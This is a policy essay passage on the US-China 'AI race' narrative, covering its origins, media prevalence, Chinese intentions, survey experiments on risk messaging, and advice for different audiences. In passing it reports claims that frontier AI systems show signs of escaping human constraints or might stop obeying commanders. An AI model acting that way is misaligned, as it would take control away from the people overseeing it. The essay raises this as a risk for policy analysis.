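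Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", Lawfare reports. An officer who wants more time to test a system now has to argue against that position. Politicians can come under pressure too. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scientists, and allies of the technology industry attacked him for it, according to *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that race language makes it hard for the United States and China to cooperate "without appearing to concede advantage".

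### Where the narrative came from

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that either race rhetoric or an actual race could make conflict more likely or encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced its ambitions.

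Ó hÉigeartaigh's later chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) is much more critical. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A related passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

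In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors also released *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies as "power brokers". One co-author set out much of its evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the US fall behind China. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the same argument against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models.

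The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes how industry and national security figures also use the argument to oppose competition and privacy rules. Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* adds that much of the rhetoric draws on old racial fears of domination by China and the idea that East and West are opposed civilisations. Audiences who think of the other side that way will find it harder to imagine an agreement that both sides would keep.

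This history shows that many people who promote the narrative profit from it. They aren't necessarily wrong, since a company can exaggerate a real threat. It's also unclear how much the narrative drives policy, because people have used it to support opposite policies, some of which might have gone ahead under another slogan. Anthropic says the United States must stay ahead, so it wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the country still needed a "metric for winning".

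### How often the press used it

Two studies by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, measured how common talk of an AI race was before ChatGPT. For the first, researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for descriptions of AI as a race between two or more actors, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They then noted whether each writer used the idea to explain the world or call for a change, or criticised it.

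The number of articles with this "competition frame" grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain events. Americans who used it to call for action were most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department, which fits the later account of who promoted the narrative. Those abroad were most often from the French and Russian governments.

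The second CSET study covered more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush, and a world without work. By 2020, competition appeared about as often as the other three together. General news outlets had increasingly converged on it, while specialist foreign policy outlets had come to use a more varied mix of frames. But more than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames, and many were financial reports.

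Competition was the most common of these stories about AI, but most coverage included none of them. The counts stop in 2020, and they don't measure how the coverage affected what people did.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public words and behaviour. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers aren't independent of each other.

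Chinese policy documents support their view. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

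Other evidence points towards competition. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), the Chinese commentator Zhou Li writes that all major countries see AI as a key field for seizing the commanding heights of future development. Zhou describes a fierce and escalating contest between models, with Chinese companies closing the gap. Race language is not confined to the West, although Zhou describes competition for industry and influence more than a sprint to superintelligence.

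Chinese companies are also becoming more ambitious. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to be taking AGI increasingly seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative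 Chinese outlet.

The essay also supports part of the argument about speech. It lists geopolitical narratives, export controls and exclusive clubs of countries among the reasons trust between the major powers keeps falling, and says this loss of trust holds back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. But China wants the export controls lifted, so it has a reason to describe them as a threat to safety.

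The essay also doesn't call for slowing down. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a digest from the journal's website, recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such projects might build some trust, but they would reveal little about whether China would limit its best models.

Senior Chinese officials have made similar statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping's call in July for measures to "forestall loss of control", and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning against "reckless competition among countries". MIRI, which wants international limits on AI, picked these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. The statements are weak evidence of what China would do, because it gives up nothing by making them.

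The evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI without an obvious crash programme to build superintelligence. The trust dilemma, however, depends on whether China would hold back if the United States did. A country that isn't racing today might start if its rival paused and victory looked possible.

### Races against rivals who were far behind

Mistaken beliefs about a rival have sped up dangerous projects before. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about production. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from spy flights, but he couldn't publish them without revealing how much the United States could see.

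The United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, but it kept building more. The American force grew from 40 that year to more than 1,000 by 1967, and the Soviet Union later overtook it. Talk of a missile gap had helped create political support for new missiles, but rivalry between the armed services and a real Soviet missile programme also contributed, so the false belief in a gap can't explain the whole build-up.

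The atomic bomb is a closer parallel to a secret AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project's leaders went ahead with the first test even though they believed there was a small chance it would ignite the atmosphere. By late 1944, Allied investigators had established that Germany was far from building a bomb, yet the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason.

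In both cases, people had built careers, factories and war plans around the race by the time they learned the truth. An accurate estimate of Chinese progress would therefore be most useful before a large government project exists.

### The danger of denying a real rivalry

Playing down a real race can also be a mistake. If the chance that China would hold back is really 30%, then in the trust dilemma the American government can expect a payoff of 1.2 from holding back and 2.3 from racing. A government that believed a reassuring estimate of 75% would wrongly hold back. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies the usual argument for racing as the claim that China will race whatever the United States does, so diplomacy would only waste time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made much the same objection to a pause.

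The rivalry is real in some areas. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips raised the cost of AI development there. Chinese companies have responded with models that need less computing power and hardware that complies with the restrictions. China has reportedly told its leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Militaries are competing too, and even the *Qiushi* essay describes faster deployment of autonomous weapons and command systems that leave people less time to decide.

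In a 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson sees two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between the superpowers. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, treats the contest as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China but not for other countries.

Aschenbrenner's argument for racing is partly about safety. A country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for alignment work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by China.

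Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China would neither attack before the United States succeeded nor resist its terms afterwards. He also assumes that Washington would want to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. These are good objections to the plan, but they don't show that China would hold back. Aschenbrenner's case is most persuasive for a government that has already decided how much of its lead it will give up, and for what.

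Governments can also improve a rival's expectations without pretending that the rival is harmless. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest sharing alignment research, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system. Sharing research would be more convincing than a friendly speech because it gives the rival something useful.

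### Has talk made anyone move faster?

The evidence that race talk has sped up AI development is thin. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies such as Palantir and Scale AI were warning about China. But AI also became much more capable in those years, which would have been a reason to spend more anyway. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after the campaign against it, but his main stated objection was that the bill targeted the largest models regardless of how people used them.

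Some of the more direct evidence comes from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This fits the theory's prediction that talk of a race makes restraint harder to defend politically. But it is one person's remark, relayed by another attendee, and it doesn't show that any Chinese developer moved faster as a result.

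Talk of a race hasn't ruled out cooperation. Trump has long insisted that America must win, yet on 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese record of the meeting gives little more detail, so the agreement may not lead to anything. But a leader known for promising victory may find it easier to defend an agreement at home than a leader whose opponents already call him weak.

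Researchers could test this better by giving officials the same facts about a rival, describing the situation as a race to only some of them, and seeing whether those officials accept less safety testing. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment comes close, since players took more risks when they were behind or after their opponent had taken one, but they were responding to the opponent's moves rather than to rhetoric about the opponent.

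Even if race talk influences governments, it may have less effect on the companies that build the systems. In Gan's model, developers race because the first to arrive wins a valuable prize, and they would still have that incentive if nobody talked about a race with China. Race talk probably has more effect on governments' willingness to restrain those companies, because a law or treaty needs public support and some confidence that the other side will follow.

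## How to explain these risks to different audiences

Warning people about advanced AI may also make them want it. A defence minister who hears that AI could let one country disarm all the others has good reason to fear the technology, but also a reason to get it first. Staying silent would avoid this problem but leave people unprepared for the danger.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom studies the harm that spreading true information can do. An "idea hazard" is a general idea that creates danger even without the details. For example, once one country has shown that an atomic bomb works, others know that building one is worth trying. An "attention hazard" comes from drawing attention to something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, so pointing out the most powerful ones saves them work.

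The claim that AI could bring lasting dominance is mostly an attention hazard. Anyone can find it in books and speeches, but a leader who hears it from ten experts in a month will probably take it more seriously. Hiding the claim wouldn't work. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire because people assume that a secret must be valuable. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, it became a bestseller.

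Something like an attention hazard may have occurred in Washington. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT came out, senior officials grew more concerned about AGI, and three ideas became popular in policy circles: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Combined with the story of a race against China, these ideas led officials who took AI very seriously to adopt a strategy of making sure China didn't build AGI first, rather than conclude that everyone should slow down.

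### Does fear of AI make people want restraint?

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, with 1,000 in each of China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human involvement. They also rated AI's benefits and its risks, including job losses, manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence.

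People who saw more risk in AI supported military AI slightly more, although the researchers had expected them to support it less. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support, after adjusting for perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and other factors. The gap between the lowest and highest possible risk scores therefore corresponds to a difference in support of about 0.6 points, compared with 2.7 points for perceived benefits. The pattern held even for the fully autonomous weapon, which was the least popular use in every country.

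Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think AI is dangerous, expect other countries to build it anyway, and conclude that their own army needs it. Others may rate both risks and benefits highly because they think AI is important. Some people may also choose high numbers for most questions, which would also help explain the surprising finding that people with more confidence in international rules supported military AI more. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations or show that warnings cause support for military AI. But campaigners shouldn't assume that frightened people will want restraint.

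People tend to prefer safety to innovation when they have to choose between AI policies. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal randomly favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. People chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two choices.

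Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This makes it harder to promote an agreement to slow down, because China and the United States are the countries it would need most. Americans strongly preferred safety to innovation, though, so safety may be a better place to start with them than international cooperation.

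### What happened when researchers tested messages

One randomised experiment has compared a race message with messages about shared danger. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of an American survey published in January 2019, describes how researchers divided 2,000 people into four groups. All of them read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read one of these messages:

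- a race message, which quoted an official comparing China's AI effort to the Manhattan Project
- a war-risk message, which said that both countries might deploy systems they could not control and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war
- a common-humanity message, which described the same danger but quoted Stephen Hawking on creating AI "for the good of the world".

The response tables in the survey's *Appendix B* give these results:

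| Extra message | Want more US investment in military AI | Oppose it | Want the US to work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Race | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. It reduced support for military investment. The researchers reported a 27% reduction in agreement, but the share who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The race message didn't raise support. However, even the group with no extra message had read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show how people respond to hearing about a race for the first time. It also took place before ChatGPT existed.

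The experiment also showed that many people don't see a conflict between racing and cooperating. Of those who wanted cooperation with China, 29% also wanted more military investment. The war-risk message made people more likely to treat the two as alternatives. Anyone arguing for restraint should therefore explain that a military build-up can make cooperation harder.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue against leading with extinction when trying to mobilise the public. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, by repeatedly showing 1,063 Americans four messages and asking them to choose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last.

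Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect to their own lives. But their test measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone later signed a petition or called a politician. The six themes didn't include rivalry with China or the seizure of power, so the results don't show how to discuss either.

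Warnings about extinction can still change what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restrictions rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. The survey had no comparison group, and the attendees were unusual, as their initial median of 50% suggests. A long discussion may persuade people who are already interested, while a short warning does little to mobilise everyone else.

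*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an even smaller experiment on expectations of cooperation, which matter most in a trust dilemma. About half of the 42 participants first imagined being the US president and learning of a Chinese AI breakthrough. The scenario may have made cooperation seem more likely, but the sample was far too small to settle this, and all participants were recruited from one online channel.

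These experiments mostly tested members of the public. Advice on speaking to officials, company staff or readers in other countries rests largely on judgement, as does all the wording advice below.

### The general public

Most Americans already think leading in AI matters, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. But they don't always apply this view when choosing apps. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, it became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores.

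The economic transition is probably the best place to start with this audience. In a five-country survey described by Trippenbach and colleagues, 57% of people worried about AI's effect on jobs. But people in focus groups rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A speaker who only says that jobs are at risk may therefore make people anxious without giving them anything to ask a politician for.

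When people are worried about their jobs, it would be better to ask who gets the money when a company replaces its staff with AI, and which law could change that, than to say "China will take our jobs unless we automate first." That slogan turns their worry into support for a race with China, but governments would have to answer those questions even if China had no AI companies.

### Legislators

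Many American legislators have heard the argument that regulation would help China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Legislators may also underestimate how cautious their voters are. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, degrees and senior jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and many legislators belong to that group.

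All three risks concern legislators, but concentrated power affects their position most directly. A president who could run ministries and armed forces with obedient AI would need a legislature much less. If wages fall, legislators would also have to replace the lost tax revenue.

Supporters of regulation can argue to legislators that the legislature needs a way to check whoever controls these systems, whether or not the country is ahead. This argument is more durable than "we need safety rules so that America can win", which could gain votes but gives legislators persuaded by it a reason to drop the rules once somebody shows that they cause delays.

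### Security officials

Security officials already know what a country could gain by leading in AI, and some of their colleagues in government focus on almost nothing else. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of China in September 2026, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. With security officials, "decisive strategic advantage" is the phrase most likely to encourage racing, because it makes almost any risk look worth taking.

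Coordination failure is the risk closest to the work of national security officials. They may respond best to arguments about what their own side could lose, which don't require trusting China. A rushed AI system might stop obeying its commanders, a rival might steal it, or an insider might use it to bypass the chain of command.

Bostrom also argues that a country far ahead in military technology may gain little security by moving faster, especially if its secrets leak sooner as the gap grows. Its rivals then get the new weapons too, and any later war is more destructive. Such a country might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. This will persuade officials only if they think their lead is comfortable, and many would say the lead over China isn't.

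### People who work at AI companies

Many employees of AI companies already think AI is dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios reported that researcher Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

Giving AI experts more to read about the danger may not achieve much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts became slightly more concerned after being given articles about safety, but the data were too weak to show that the articles had caused the change.

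Coordination failure is the obvious risk to discuss with employees of AI companies, since their employers are racing each other. It is best to avoid saying "Someone will build it, so it had better be us", because that turns concern about safety into a reason to speed up. It would be more useful to ask what evidence would make their company slow down, and who could overrule that decision. They should also hear about concentrated power, because a chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's systems might still need their help, and they would be the first people able to refuse.

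### Readers in China

The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of 1,028 students at two leading Beijing universities in April 2024 found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. They ranked misaligned AI the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction. But more students supported government regulation than opposed it, by 31% to 6%. Students at elite universities don't represent the country, and the survey came before China's leaders gave some of their stronger warnings about AI. However, Lundgren and Tallberg also found strong support for regulation in China.

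Coordination is again the main concern, and it is probably best to start with China's own interest in keeping control of its AI systems. Chinese readers will resist any call for restraint that sounds like a way to preserve America's lead. "Democracies must win" is even worse, because it implies that the goal is for China to lose.

The drawback of this advice is that a message about keeping AI under state control leaves out the danger that a state will use AI to control its people. A full account of concentrated power should include that danger, even if it makes Chinese officials less willing to listen. English-language essays also reach Beijing, so a writer can't tell readers in Washington that victory is everything and expect Chinese readers to notice only the part about cooperation.

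### Countries without leading AI companies

People in countries without leading AI companies could suffer from a catastrophe they had no chance to prevent. But the economic transition is likely to concern them most, because their governments have no such companies to tax. Their next biggest concern is likely to be their dependence on foreign governments and companies.

Most of the countries whose publics preferred international regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment have no leading AI company. Among these publics, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies to government regulation, and South Africans had no clear preference between the two. So attacks on "big tech" may win less support there than campaigners expect.

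Telling governments "don't get left behind" could encourage them to fund a national competitor or join one side of the race without asking for anything in return. They could instead ask for seats on inspection bodies, a share of AI profits, and early warning of serious incidents.

In parts of Europe, distrust of Russia, rather than of China, may lead people to want more military AI. Jungherr and colleagues found that people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland who distrusted Russia more also supported military AI more, but trust in China had no clear link to support in any of the nine countries studied.

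### Three statements rewritten

Each original statement below contains some truth but encourages a race. The rewrites put the losses that would also fall on the winner first.

| Risk | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Failed coordination | "Whoever gets there first controls the world." | "If AI escapes its makers' control, the country that built it first loses along with everyone else." |
| Economic transition | "AI will take half of all office jobs, and only the countries that lead will prosper." | "AI could push down wages even in the countries that build it. Laws passed soon will help decide who gets the money." |
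| Concentrated power | "If a dictatorship gets powerful AI first, it will rule forever." | "AI could let a few people run an army without needing soldiers to agree. That could happen in any country, including the one that wins." |

The original statement about coordination leaves out the chance that nobody will control the system, and that a rival might attack before it is finished. The rewrite doesn't mention that the first developer could gain enormous power if it can control the system. A speaker should acknowledge this if asked.

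On the economy, the original states a forecast as fact and assumes that workers do well when their country does. The rewrite leaves out cheaper goods and the possibility that wages will rise for years before they fall. It also leaves out an advantage of leading in AI, that a government with successful AI companies has more profit to tax.

The original claim about dictatorship leaves out what could happen to the winner's own citizens, and the rewrite leaves out real differences between governments. A ruler who faces no elections or independent courts has fewer checks to remove, and people in a democracy have good reason to fear domination from abroad.

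Researchers could test these rewrites by repeating the 2019 experiment and adding a group that reads nothing about an arms race.

### Is it misleading to play down the prize?

A speaker who never mentions the power that AI could bring leaves out something important. Listeners who find out later may stop trusting the speaker, and they can't guard against concentrated power if nobody has told them about it. This is a good objection to never mentioning the power, but it applies much less to emphasizing it less. Speakers can mention it while making clear that it depends on keeping control of the system, and that even the winning country's citizens might end up worse off.

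Many officials already know about the prize, so avoiding the subject with them achieves little, but repeating it can still make it more prominent in their decisions. They are more likely to learn something from evidence about how systems escape control or how a coup might work. Officials in smaller countries, or those new to the subject, may not have thought much about the prize.

### Amodei's essay and the credibility of AI companies

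In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei tries to warn people without sensationalism. He asks writers to avoid "doomerism", admits that AI may advance more slowly than he expects, and favours limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger. He also discusses what the winner of an AI race could lose. He wants limits on how democracies use AI against their own people, and names AI companies as a possible threat because they could manipulate their users.

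But Amodei also makes the prize vivid. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and compares fighting it to "a war between humans and mice". Bostrom would call this an evocation hazard, in which a vivid description sets off reactions that dry prose would not. Amodei concludes that an authoritarian country must not be the first to have AI that builds its own successors, and that democracies should deny China advanced chips. A Chinese official could read those passages as a reason to speed up China's AI development.

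Amodei fears what the Chinese government might do with powerful AI, so leaving China out would have hidden part of his view. In January he was sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but made an exception for biological weapons because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." That sentence is a good model for other warnings because it describes a loss that rivals share and doesn't depend on anyone trusting them. By September he was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

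News coverage of a long essay can emphasize its warnings over its remedies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Dario Amodei's description of AI as "such a glittering prize" that people would struggle to restrain it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, noted that headlines focused on Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear, although Kahn thought the proposed remedies were more newsworthy. A writer who wants readers to hear about a remedy should put it in the same sentence as the warning.

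Who delivers a warning also affects how people hear it. Quartz pointed out that Amodei was asking society to restrain a technology that his own company was racing to build. Kahn said the essay was not insincere but was partly marketing, because Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it win business customers. Amodei's forecasting record is also mixed. In early 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the figure was still about 20–40% in January 2026.

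A company's warning can be true even if the company benefits from it, and its staff may know things about unreleased systems that nobody else does. Listeners can judge a speaker's sincerity by what the speaker gives up. Coxon gave up a job, but Anthropic's support for chip controls is weaker evidence because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. New York legislator Alex Bores told followers to look at what companies pay their lobbyists to do, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported. A company that supported such audits of its own systems, and published results that embarrassed it, would give people a better reason to believe its warnings.
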